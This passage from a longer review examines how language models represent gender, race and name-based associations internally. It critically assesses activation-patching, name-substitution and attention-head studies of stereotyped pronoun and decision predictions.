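Prakash and Lee (2024) test early layers at the occupation most directly, in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*. They studied LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 40 male-stereotyped occupations, 15 female-stereotyped ones and 15 templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ was fired because". In five trials with random pairs of occupations, swapping the residual stream at the occupation in early layers often reversed the ranking of "he" and "she". When they swapped MLP and attention outputs separately, the early MLP layers accounted for most of the effect.

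In their main experiment, Prakash and Lee put "wrestler" and "nanny" into each template and stored the output of every MLP layer at the occupation's last token. They then ran the other occupations in the same templates, inserting the "nanny" outputs for male-stereotyped occupations and the "wrestler" outputs for female-stereotyped ones. In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, swapping the output of a single layer between 1 and 6 reversed the order in many sentences. Swapping layers 1 to 5 together reversed it in 75% of sentences for LLaMA-3-8B and 73% for Mistral-7B. Reversals were less common in LLaMA-2-7B.

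These percentages measure how often the logit difference D changed sign, not how far it moved. If D starts at 0.2 for one occupation and 2.5 for another, a shift of −1 reverses the first but not the second. The swap does work in both directions, since one of the published examples is a childcare worker who changes from "she" to "he". But about 73% of the occupations are male-stereotyped, so the overall rate mostly reflects the effect of the "nanny" outputs on them.

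Some of the sentences that didn't reverse contained occupations of several tokens. Prakash and Lee's example is "entrepreneur", which splits into "entrepr", "ene" and "ur". A swap at "ur" leaves the earlier tokens intact, and later heads can read those instead. When they paired "entrepreneur" with "librarian", which has the same number of tokens, and swapped the MLP outputs at every token, the order reversed. This fits the enrichment account if the model enriches every token of a word, but the larger swap also replaces more of the information that identifies the occupation.

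The swap keeps the embedding of "doctor" and everything attention adds there, but the "nanny" outputs still usually determined the pronoun. Like the severed runs in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, this is good evidence that the pronoun depends on something the early MLP layers write at the occupation, which could be a gender component or the identity of a nanny.

### Whether the sentence is still about a doctor

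Prakash and Lee tested for this identity confound. For each model, they took 20 sentences in which the order had reversed, let the model write 30 more tokens with layers 1 to 5 swapped, and checked whether the text still concerned the original occupation. They write in the main text that the occupation appears in most cases, but they report lower figures in the appendix: 8 of 20 texts for LLaMA-3-8B, 11 for Mistral-7B and 15 for LLaMA-2-7B. The rest include nonsensical texts and texts that they couldn't clearly link to the occupation, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the swap changed the occupation, for example from doctor to nanny. The pronoun switched in all the LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B texts and in 80% of the LLaMA-2-7B texts.

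Of the 60 texts, 34 passed, which gives the enrichment account some support. If the swap had turned one occupation into another, these texts should have drifted towards childcare or wrestling. But a model can repeat a word from the prompt without using much of its meaning. In one example, LLaMA-3-8B continues "The architect yelled that" with "she is a thief" and then repeats the whole sentence. The embedding of "architect" was never swapped, so a head that copies earlier words could have supplied the word again, while the heads that determine the pronoun could have relied on what the MLP layers wrote. The workplace test described earlier for nurses would be stricter, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

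### From the occupation to the pronoun

Prakash and Lee next applied the logit lens at the last position and found the stereotyped order in more than 70% of sentences by layer 20 in LLaMA-3-8B and by layer 22 in the other two models. They expected a limited set of attention heads to copy the bias from the occupation to the last position. To find these heads, they used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each head, instead of running the model once per head. Swapping the 10 to 100 highest-scoring heads at the words after the occupation didn't reverse the order in any of the models.

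Apart from the top head, the heads within a layer had similar scores, so Prakash and Lee concluded that the copying is spread across whole layers. For each sentence, they found the 90 highest-scoring heads and swapped all the attention output in every layer up to layer 20 that contained at least one of them. This reversed the order in many sentences, but it required swapping an average of 15 layers in LLaMA-3-8B and 18 in the other two models.

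| What they swapped | Where | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers 1–5 | Occupation | 75% | 73% | Fewer |
| Up to 100 top heads | Words after the occupation | None | None | None |
| Whole attention layers, up to layer 20 | Words after the occupation | 80% | Under 50% | About 70% |
| Whole attention layers, up to layer 25 | Words after the occupation | Not tested | 83% | 85% |
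| MLP layers 21 and above | Last position | 7% | 3% | None |

The remaining sentences reversed when the swap covered every layer. This must happen if the swap includes every position after the occupation, because the words there are the same in both sentences, and the same words with the same attention outputs give the same pronoun preference. Swapping 18 of the first 20 layers is close to this case. The high rates therefore show that information from the occupation passes through attention, which is true on both accounts, but not whether the heads copy a gender association or create one.

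The last row of the table matters more for the combination account. If a late MLP layer turned the identity of the occupation into a pronoun, swapping the MLP layers above 20 at the last position should often have reversed which pronoun was more likely. It almost never did, so these layers rarely decide the order. They could still widen the gap between the pronouns, as Prakash and Lee suggest, since counting reversals wouldn't show that. A lookup could also happen at the last position in MLP layers below 21, which lie within the range where the preference forms and weren't swapped in this experiment.

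The exceptions mostly came from two templates in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B: male-stereotyped occupations with "cried because" and female-stereotyped ones with "yelled because". Prakash and Lee think these late layers associate the verbs with a gender. But if both sentences contain "cried", as in their main experiment, any effect of the verb alone is the same in both runs, so a swap can't reveal it. The late layers must also have responded to the occupation, or to something derived from it. "Cried because" may simply bring D close to zero for male-stereotyped occupations, as in the earlier worked example, where D was −0.4 for the carpenter. Even a swap with a small effect could then change the sign of D. Alternatively, the late layers may respond to a particular occupation combined with a particular verb, as the combination account would allow. Comparing the size of the change in D across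 verbs would help to distinguish these explanations.

Prakash and Lee also retrained either MLP layers 1 to 4 or the 100 heads that most often scored highly, using 18,380 text samples with the gendered words swapped. The paper defines its bias score as the share of cases in which a model prefers the anti-stereotypical sentence. However, the original models score 0.99 or 1.00 on the occupation sentences and training lowers the score, so the numbers make sense only as the share of stereotyped preferences, with 0.5 as neutral. Training the MLP layers left the score at 1.00 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.99 in LLaMA-3-8B, but lowered it to 0.68 in Mistral-7B. Training the heads gave scores of 0.99 in LLaMA-2-7B, 0.65 in LLaMA-3-8B and 0.69 in Mistral-7B.

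In LLaMA-3-8B, intervening on early MLP layers worked much worse than intervening on attention heads, although a simple reading of the enrichment account implies that those layers should be the best place to intervene. This is weak evidence against the account, since training can fail to find a change that would have worked, and training the heads may only have taught them to offset a bias they receive. Prakash and Lee themselves present the comparison as a way to build intuitions.

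### A stereotype without a person

LLaMA-3-8B tends to continue the prompt "Washing the dishes is the duty of the" with "wife" or "women". The prompt doesn't mention a person, so the association must come from the activity. When Prakash and Lee replaced "dishes" with "road", the continuations included words such as "people" and "municipality". Replacing it with "car" led to "man".

They then replaced the output of MLP layer 1 alone at "dishes" with its output from "road" or "car". With the output from "road", "residents", "municipality" and "government" replaced words such as "wife", "kitchen" and "maid" among the 20 most likely tokens. With the output from "car", the top tokens included "owner", "car", "driver" and "man", and the probability of "woman" fell sharply. Prakash and Lee conclude that layer 1 derives both a "household" feature and a "woman" feature from "dishes".

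The predictions after the swap include "car", roughly as if someone were washing a car, so the layer 1 output seems to have carried the identity of the object. The change from "woman" to "man" could have followed from that at any later stage. It is also doubtful that "dishes" by itself leans female, since people eat from dishes and restaurants serve them. The association may belong to the combination of "washing" and "dishes". Attention could form this combination at "dishes" in the first layers, or it could arise later, when the model processes "duty". Inserting the output of "dishes" from a sentence such as "Breaking the dishes is the duty of the" would help distinguish these possibilities.

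The choice of "wife" over "woman" depends on later processing. Without the final "the", the model still gave "woman" and "women" a high probability but gave "wife" a lower one than before. Swapping the MLP outputs of layers 4 to 15 at the last position brought "wife" into the ten most likely tokens. For this one prompt, the exact stereotyped word comes from combining an association with the grammar of the sentence, even if the association starts at "dishes".

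### Gender from outside the occupation

A swap between two occupations always brings in a new occupation. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma et al., 2025) avoids this by taking the inserted states from words that don't name an occupation. It studies clinical vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients, written by OLMo-7B-Instruct. The prompt names a condition, and the model has to supply the patient's gender. The model made 98% of sarcoidosis patients and 94% of multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 64% and 76% in the United States.

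Ahsan and colleagues stored the MLP outputs at "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them into the vignette prompt, one layer and one token at a time. They measured how much of the remaining distance to certainty the probability of "Male" covered:

(p\* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability before the swap and p\* the probability after it. Averaged over six conditions, the effect was concentrated in layer 18 at the last token of the condition's name. For sarcoidosis and rheumatoid arthritis, an earlier token worked better, perhaps because "rheumatoid" already identifies the disease.

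At its normal strength, the layer 18 output didn't change the patient's gender in the finished vignettes. When Ahsan and colleagues multiplied it by two or more, every patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis became male. The new vignettes were about as predictable to a second language model as the old ones, so the scaling didn't seem to damage the text. The experiment shows that later layers respond to a male signal at the condition's name, but not that the name previously carried a female one, because "Male" states a gender outright and the amplified signal is stronger than what the model normally produces there. For the same reason, the model's own association may not arise at layer 18, which may only be where an added signal is most likely to reach later positions.

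The same method worked with words that imply a gender without stating it. The activation for "prostate", taken from a prompt about prostate cancer, also made every patient male when scaled. The activation for "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of female colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without scaling.

Ahsan and colleagues then inserted the "prostate" output into sentences about occupations. They filled the templates of Vig and colleagues with 28 female-stereotyped occupations and kept the 46 sentences that OLMo continued with a female pronoun. They used 20 of these to choose a scaling factor of five. The swap then changed the gender in all but one of the other 26. In "The nurse was fired because she repeatedly failed to follow", for example, "she" became "he" and the other words stayed the same.

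This result helps with the identity confound. "Prostate" doesn't name a male-dominated job that later layers could look up, so its output must have affected the pronoun through something that "prostate" shares with other male-associated words. Later layers can therefore use a common gender signal, as the enrichment account requires. The result doesn't show that they normally receive a female signal from "nurse", because a signal at five times its usual strength might override a late lookup just as easily as an early gender component.

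Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether inserting a gender changes the model's clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and inserted the vector of "Female" or "Male" at the last position of the prompt. OLMo judged 3.5 percentage points more patients to be at risk of depression with the "Female" vector than with the "Male" one, close to the 3.6-point difference when the prompt stated the gender. This result fits both accounts, because the association with depression could have come with the inserted vector or later layers could have added it.

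### Race and other group identities

Race was harder to change than gender. In OLMo's output, 69% of sarcoidosis patients were Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% in the United States. Swaps at several tokens affected the result, both in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, but swapping a single layer had less effect than it did for gender, even after scaling. Swapping neighbouring layers together worked better, and a window extending five layers to each side worked best. Ahsan and colleagues infer that information about race is more dispersed, and *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also describes it as distributed across a model's internal features. The results from larger windows only partly support this, because Zhang and Nanda found that swapping several layers together can have a greater effect than the sum of the single swaps. If race is dispersed,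 a test that removes one direction at one token will miss more of a racial stereotype than of a gender stereotype.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave small Llama and Qwen models 14,024 multiple-choice questions with an instruction that assigned an identity, such as "You are an Asian student". They compared pairs of identities on the questions that the model answered correctly with one identity and wrongly with the other, which left 188 questions for "White" and "Black" in Llama 3.2 1B. Swapping MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects across all ten pairs. In the first MLP layer, a swap at the identity word alone had almost as much effect as a swap at every position, and the effect shrank quickly in later layers.

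Early MLP processing followed by middle-layer attention resembles subject enrichment followed by extraction. Poonia and Jain also found that the early layers influence where the heads attend. Some heads attended more to words for racial groups, but much less when MLP outputs from "good" replaced those at "Asian". In the earlier formula, an occupation could likewise affect both its gender coordinate and how strongly that coordinate counts.

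However, the study is weak evidence about stereotypes. The racial identities changed the model's accuracy in no clear stereotyped pattern. Zhang and Nanda also note that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so a large effect there may show only that the swap has replaced the word. *It's How You Ask* (2026) swapped states between 1,034 pairs of prompts that differ in gender-associated wording and found the largest effects in layers 0 to 7 of 28. But it measured the change in the whole distribution of next words, not in a stereotyped choice, and the effect was still more than 80% as large at layer 22.

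### When a weaker group representation goes with more bias

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that a stronger signal for race went with weaker stereotyping in Llama 3, the opposite of what the experiments so far would suggest for a group signal at the subject. They compared the base model with the aligned version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Their 9,232 prompts either asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype or asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

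In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the pairing task, where random choice would give 50%, it raised the share of stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%. When Sun and colleagues used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model made stereotyped pairings only 38.5% of the time. When they added a prefix indicating that "black" and "white" referred to colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as without the prefix.

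To see what the words represented, they took the vectors at "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts in the 8-billion-parameter models and inserted them at a placeholder in the question "What does [MASK] refer to? Choose one: race or color." The score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise for "race", averaged over layers. For the aligned model, it was 0.188 in the pairing prompts, 0.189 when the prompt indicated colour, and −0.345 for the names. For the base model, it was close to zero in all three. This use of patching is a form of decoding. It shows what information the model can extract from a vector, but not whether the model uses that information in the pairing task.

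In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues took the vectors of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the aligned 8-billion-parameter model as it processed the pairing prompts. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average. Inserting the vectors in layers 5 to 14 reduced the pairing of "black" with negative words from 100% to 75%, while insertions after layer 18 had little or no effect. Fine-tuning the model to treat the two words as racial terms also worked better in earlier layers, reducing stereotyped pairings to 42.3% in layers 1 to 20 and to 58.7% in layers 21 to 32.

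Sun and colleagues suggest that representing race activates safety training, which then suppresses the stereotype, but they didn't observe that suppression directly. Part of the fall could also come from disrupting the task, because the inserted vectors lack whatever the original ones had absorbed from the pairing prompt. Vectors from "Color: black and white" would be a suitable comparison. The pairings may also reflect more than racial bias, because the colour black has negative associations of its own in English and Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial.

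The results partly fit the enrichment account, because what the early layers represent at "black" affects the pairing. But they contradict its simplest form, in which removing the group component always weakens the stereotype. If later layers suppress a stereotype when they detect race, the output depends on both stages, and the subject's representation may contain the association even when the answer is unbiased. The same could happen with gender in an aligned model, where removing the gender component from "nurse" might also remove the signal that triggers this suppression.

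## Name substitution: what first names carry and what context adds

Replacing "Logan" with "Alejandra" changes the meaning of a sentence much less than replacing one occupation with another, because a first name has little meaning beyond what it suggests about a person's gender, ethnicity or age. Hundreds of names also fit almost any sentence about a person. Name substitution assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on the name. This usually holds for people the reader has never heard of, but as An and Rudinger (2023) point out in *Nichelle and Nancy*, it fails for "What year was Adam Smith born?", where changing "Adam" to "Bessie" changes the right answer.

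### A name's gender coordinate

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly four open models associate 470 first names with a gender. The names come from US records and cover four racial or ethnic groups. For 221 of the names, at least 98% of the people with the name share a gender, while for 109, between 10% and 90% are women.

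The researchers computed a gender direction from nine of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs, leaving out "Mary" and "John" so that no first name would influence it. They then put every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences, averaged each name's vectors across the sentences, and took the dot product of that average with the gender direction. A positive dot product means female. To check the direction, they trained a classifier on 70% of the names to predict whether most people with a name are women, and tested it on the rest.

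| Model | Whole vector | Gender coordinate only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

Always answering "female" would be right for about 54% of the names. In every model except Mistral-7B, the single coordinate does about as well as the whole vector or better. The whole-vector classifier probably overfits, because it has thousands of dimensions and only about 330 training names. The direction comes from words such as "mother" and "father", so its success with names is good evidence that names and these words share a gender component. The accuracies are still modest, and ambiguous names can explain only some of the errors, because for more than three quarters of the names, at least 90% of the people with that name are of one gender.

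An and colleagues also asked each model whether a name was male or female. The probability of "female", the gender coordinate and the actual share of women were all strongly correlated in all four models. They coded the actual shares as ten equally spaced steps, so the step from 0% to 2% counts as much as the one from 25% to 50%. The correlations therefore show that the models put names in roughly the right order, but not that the coordinate is proportional to the share of women.

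These results fit the enrichment account, but the paper doesn't state which layer the vectors come from. Later attention heads could use the gender component if the vectors come from a middle layer, but not if they come from the last layer, since no attention heads follow it.

### Gender-neutral names

A coordinate can place a name anywhere between male and female, but a model's answers are often less graded. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee et al., 2024) tested how five language models sort first names into male, female and neutral. On US names, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 92% of the male names and 97% of the female ones, but only 16% of the neutral ones. Llama 3 correctly labelled 13% of the neutral names. Llama 2 got almost all of them right, but only because it labelled nearly every name neutral.

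The labels make the models look worse than they are, because a name can count as both neutral and male. A name counts as neutral if girls and boys each made up at least 10% of the babies given it in a year, and as male if at least 85% were boys. A name that is 88% male meets both rules, and "male" is a reasonable guess for it.

The gender associated with some names also changes over time. In the US data, "Victory" was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. Adding the year of birth to the prompt, which should help with such names, lowered accuracy on neutral US names for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku. These models apparently did not adjust the name's association to the year. All five models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

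*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) plots names by their vectors in a Google embedding model. Male and female names form separate groups, while 25 neutral names, including "Jordan" and "Riley", are scattered across the plot rather than clustered between the two groups. Each neutral name may therefore have its own gender association, which averaging over the neutral names would hide.

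### An occupation in the same sentence

To test the effect of context, An and colleagues used a prompt made up of the statement "Dakota is a nurse", the question "Is Dakota male or female?" and the start of the answer, "Dakota is". They substituted each of the 470 names and 28 occupations into the prompt and measured the gender coordinate at the first two mentions of the name.

The first mention of the name comes before the occupation, and information flows only from left to right, so the coordinate there is the same whether Dakota is a nurse or a comedian. At the second mention, which comes after the occupation, the coordinate became more female for occupations with mostly women, such as "nurse", and more male for occupations with mostly men, such as "comedian". The probability of the answer "female" moved the same way. Repeating a name could change its vector whatever the sentence says,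 so the researchers also ran the prompt with "person" in place of the occupation.

At the second mention, the model has read "Is Dakota" but not yet "male or female", so the shift can't be a response to the question about gender. We would expect the shift if the representation of "nurse" already had a gender component, because an attention head that copied information about Dakota's job would copy that component too. But the head's weights, or an MLP layer at the second "Dakota", could also derive the gender from the identity of the job, as the combination account holds.

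The experiment doesn't show that the answer depends on the change in the name's vector either. The last position can attend to "nurse" directly, so the occupation could affect both the coordinate and the answer without one causing the other. To test this, a researcher could replace the vector at the second "Dakota" with the one from the "person" prompt.

In three of the models, occupations had less effect on the answers for strongly gendered names than for ambiguous ones. An and colleagues measured the answers as probabilities, which are compressed near 0 and 1, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that names and occupations interact. Comparing logits for each name would test this better.

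### From a name to an occupation

An and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, having the models predict a person's occupation from a biography. They used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, half of them about women, and removed names and gendered pronouns. They then paired each biography with every name, which produced over 12 million prompts across the four models.

One biography describes the author of a book of Christian devotions for sports fans. Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicts "pastor" when the name is Luis, Logan or Jerre, but "journalist" when it is Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete. Across all the biographies of pastors, the correlation between the model's accuracy with a name and the share of people with that name who are women was −0.55. For dietitians, most of whom are women, it was 0.68.

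For each occupation, the researchers then correlated the names' gender coordinates with the probability of the correct occupation, which gave an internal measure of bias. They measured the coordinate at the last mention of the name, in the question "What's Logan's occupation?" This question comes after the biography, so the coordinate can include information from the biography as well as from the name. Across occupations, the internal measure had a rank correlation with the accuracy-based measure of 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.76 in Mistral-7B, 0.86 in OLMo-7B and 0.90 in Phi-3.5-mini.

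The gender coordinate tracks a name's share of women, and the probability of the right occupation tracks accuracy, so both measures would show much the same bias even if the model never used the coordinate. The cases where they disagree are more informative. The internal measure showed no bias for some occupations where the predictions were biased, such as "nurse" and "journalist", and indicated a bias for others where the predictions had none, such as "physician" and "accountant". An and colleagues conclude that the coordinate only partly explains the biased predictions.

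A name can also have almost no effect. *It's How You Ask* added the instruction "Sign off as", followed by a common male or female name, to a range of prompts. The gender of the name made virtually no difference to the complexity or style of the answers. In the earlier formula, D = b(c) + k(c) · g(s), k(c) may have been close to zero, because the name signed to a text has little bearing on how to write it.

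### Names with more than one token

In the formula, g(s) is the coordinate of a single vector, but many names consist of several tokens. BERT has a single token for "Nancy", while GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy". (GPT-2 encodes many words differently after a space, so the split may occur only at the start of a text.)

GPT-2 splits "Nancy" into two tokens, "N" and "ancy". Neither token's embedding identifies the name, because many other words begin with "N" and "ancy" is only an ending. An attention head in an early layer has to bring information about "N" to the position of "ancy" before an MLP layer there can respond to the whole name and add a female component.

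Suppose again that negative values mean female, and that the gender coordinate at "ancy" is −0.4 in the embedding because the ending often occurs in "Nancy". Once the early layers have assembled the name, the coordinate is −2. With b = 0.5 and k = 1, a head that reads this position before assembly gives a logit difference D of 0.1, slightly in favour of "he", while one that reads it after assembly gives −1.5. If the coordinate at "N" is 0, a researcher who averages over both tokens gets −1, which makes the name look half as gendered as it does at its last token.

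When a name is split into two tokens, such as "N" and "ancy", most of the gender component must come from the layers. For a single-token name, it could already be in the embedding, where Hernandez and colleagues found the gender of first names easiest to decode. A researcher could compare one-token and two-token names that have the same share of women among their bearers. The enrichment account predicts that the gender coordinate at the last token of the two-token names grows through the early layers until it matches that of the one-token names. The combination account doesn't require this growth, because later heads could read "N" and "ancy" separately and combine them at the last position of the prompt.

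Token count is also a confound in studies of race. An and Rudinger examined 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that White names and male names are more likely than others to be single tokens. These names are also more frequent in training text. A model could therefore treat Black and White names differently because of how often they appear in training text or how many tokens they contain.

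To separate these causes, they gave a BERT model multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, inserting 686 names in turn. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. With the name "Nichelle", for example, it chose a wrong answer containing "violent" in 183 of the 5,457 cases where one was offered. This gave each name a profile covering 736 words, and they checked whether the profiles of two groups of names could be told apart.

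The profiles could distinguish most pairs of groups almost perfectly. Single-token Black female names had different profiles from single-token White female names, so token count can't explain the whole difference. But names from the same demographic group also had different profiles if they had different numbers of tokens. The pattern was weaker in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The comparisons match names by race, gender and token count but not by frequency, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

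An and Rudinger also retrained the model on questions in which every group of names appeared equally often. The differences hardly changed, which suggests that they arise mainly in pretraining.

### Race, religion and nationality

The most direct search for a representation of race at the position of a name is *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025). Nguyen and Tan described an invented college applicant by name, grades and activities, without stating a race, and asked whether to admit the person. In one set of profiles, Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

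Nguyen and Tan looked for a part of the model's vectors that, when swapped between two applicants, would change the decision as if only the name had changed. The swap produced the expected decision in up to 66% of cases at the last token of the name, and in up to 85% at the last token of the prompt, at layer 10 of 18. Chance is about 50%.

This appears to support the combination account, because the effect is stronger after the model has combined the name with its context, but both scores are hard to interpret. Names and universities differ in length, so the last token of a name in one prompt could line up with a different word in another. Nguyen and Tan think this lowered the score at the name. By the end, the model has read the qualifications and the question, and the vector may hold the advantage or disadvantage that the model gives a name rather than the race the name suggests. Swapping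 either would change the decision, so the higher score does not show which one the vector holds.

Editing the part of the vector they found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring decisions. The edit failed when they presented the same profile as a bulleted list, where averaging out the supposed race information lowered the acceptance rate by 37 percentage points. They conclude that models may represent race differently in different formats. But they made these edits at the last token, so the finding concerns the information that reaches the end of the prompt. The vector at the name could be much the same in both formats.

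Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, transferred race and gender directions more successfully. They estimated the directions on one set of prompts, neutralised them at each layer while models screened real résumés, and reduced the difference in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case. Without this edit, the models showed little bias in simple prompts, but adding a company's name and culture, or an instruction to be highly selective, produced differences of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants. The candidates' names carried the same associations in both settings, so the context must have changed how much those associations affected the models' decisions.

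*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) also uses names to signal race, such as "Hunter Becker" or "Jamal Washington". The researchers switched off units in Llama-3-8B that mattered more for Black-associated names. Switching off units chosen using financial decisions removed only about 40% of the bias in commercial transactions. They infer that racial bias is partly a general concept in the model and partly specific to the context. A mixture of enrichment and combination would produce this result, but so would a single race component at the name that different units use for different tasks.

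Other evidence also points to the context. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) traced name-based predictions of a person's profession mainly to features for formal and technical language, not to features for ethnic names. However, *Tracing the Latent Threads* found a unit in Llama-3.1-8B whose output points towards Chinese surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". It searched only the last four MLP layers, so it can't show whether earlier layers add the association.

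Most work on religion, caste and nationality examines only models' answers. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Google's Gemini estimated the Hindu and Muslim shares of India's population from names to within half a percentage point of the census. Its accuracy on caste varied by region. It reached 97.3% in Bihar for people with surnames that indicate a Scheduled Caste, such as "Paswan", but names in Rajasthan lack consistent caste markers. For nationality, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models far outperformed older neural networks because of what they had learned about the world in pretraining.

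The clearest evidence on how the network represents religion and birthplace is still the linear decoding by Hernandez and colleagues, which worked best a few layers after the embedding. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) could tell with 97% accuracy from layer 18 whether Gemma 3 was writing as a British or a Chinese academic, although the finished texts did not differ significantly in the features the study compared. The prompts stated the nationality, so the result doesn't show what a name alone would contribute.

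### Are names good enough proxies?

A first name is a poor guide to a person's identity. An and Rudinger acknowledge that people may identify differently from most others who share their name, and that the records they use rely on sex assigned at birth and US racial categories. You et al. reply that labels based on names can't be accurate for individuals but are useful in aggregate. Research on stereotypes has a stronger defense, because it studies what a model associates with "Khadijah", and that association exists whether or not it is true of any particular Khadijah.

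The problem of labels remains. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) suggests that models can infer an ethnic group only where names are representative of it. A decoder may fail to find caste in names from Rajasthan because the names don't indicate it, in which case the failure wouldn't be evidence of how the model represents caste.

Names also carry several associations at once. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence, and collected 300,000 responses. The choices varied greatly with the sentence. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. Because the models chose a name rather than completing a sentence about one, the test can't show whether an association is in the name's vector. But if age and popularity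 matter more than race, an experiment that compares names such as "Jamal" and "Hunter" has to match them on age and popularity before it can attribute a difference to race.

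## Attention heads: what carries gender from the subject to the pronoun

Any gender association that a subject such as "nurse" or "Alejandra" contributes to the pronoun has to reach the last position through at least one attention head. Researchers have found some of these heads, but it is harder to tell whether they only transmit an association or help to create it.

### Where a head looks and what it passes on

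A head has two jobs, and each uses its own fixed weights. To decide where to look, it scores every earlier position j against the current position i:

s(i, j) = x(i) · Q · x(j)

Here Q is a fixed matrix, and a softmax turns the scores into the attention weights A(i, j). The head also multiplies the vector at each position by the matrix W to get that position's value.

A stereotype could arise through W or through the head's attention. W may copy a female component that the vector at "nurse" already has (the enrichment account), or it may add the association itself (one version of the combination account). If a sentence mentions two people, the head may also attend more to the one who fits the stereotype, so that more information about that person reaches the output.

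Attention weights are never negative, so only a different value can change the sign of a head's contribution. Unequal attention therefore can't explain much in a prompt with only one person. Suppose that, at full attention, a head's value at "nurse" would contribute −3 to the logit difference D ("he" minus "she") and its value at "carpenter" would contribute +2. With an attention weight of 0.4 on "nurse" and 0.2 on "carpenter" (illustrative numbers), the head contributes −1.2 in the nurse sentence and +0.4 in the carpenter sentence. Giving "nurse" the carpenter's weight changes −1.2 to −0.6, which still favours "she".

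When a sentence mentions two people, unequal attention can decide which one the model links to the pronoun, but the stereotype behind that attention could come from the representation of the occupation or from the head. A head at "she" might attend to "nurse" because the vector at "nurse" has a female component that Q matches with "she". Or Q might link "she" directly to the identity of the occupation, in which case the association is in the head's weights.

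### Choosing between a nurse and a farmer

Vig and colleagues tested which words attention heads attend to, using sentences adapted from WinoBias and from Winogender, a similar set by Rudinger and colleagues. One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. They divided the probability of "was screaming" by that of "was caring", so a low value means that the model follows the stereotype.

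Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he", recorded how much attention each head paid from the pronoun to the earlier words, and inserted those attention weights into the original sentence. They measured how much the ratio changed. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, swapping the weights of ten heads had as much effect as swapping those of all 144. The first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5.

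Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so a few strong heads can match the combined effect of all the heads. The heads work largely independently, since the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most about 11% in any model or dataset. Of the three strongest heads on WinoBias, one attends to the candidate who fits the stereotype, one to the words just after that candidate, and one to the other candidate.

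The effect these heads carry is small. On WinoBias, changing "she" to "he" raised the ratio by 25% on average in GPT-2 small and by 105% in GPT-2 XL. In an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, the rise was 7%. By comparison, replacing "nurse" with "man" in the simpler prompts raised the ratio for those prompts more than a hundredfold in GPT-2 small. The size of the effect on the two-person sentences was only weakly correlated (0.17 to 0.26) with how differently people stereotype the two occupations. Some of the effect may therefore be unrelated to occupation, since a model might assign a higher probability to "he was screaming" than to "she was screaming" whoever the sentence is about.

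The experiment supports the idea that a stereotype can act through unequal attention, but it leaves the values unchanged, so it can't test what the heads pass on. It also has the model identify the person from a given pronoun, whereas completing "The nurse said that" requires producing a pronoun for a given person.

### Reducing attention to the likelier answer

*Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2025) introduces ATLAS, a bias-reduction method based on unequal attention. ATLAS applies to questions about two people that the text doesn't answer. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model must say who was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio b is the probability of the more likely answer divided by that of the other, so b = 1 means no preference.

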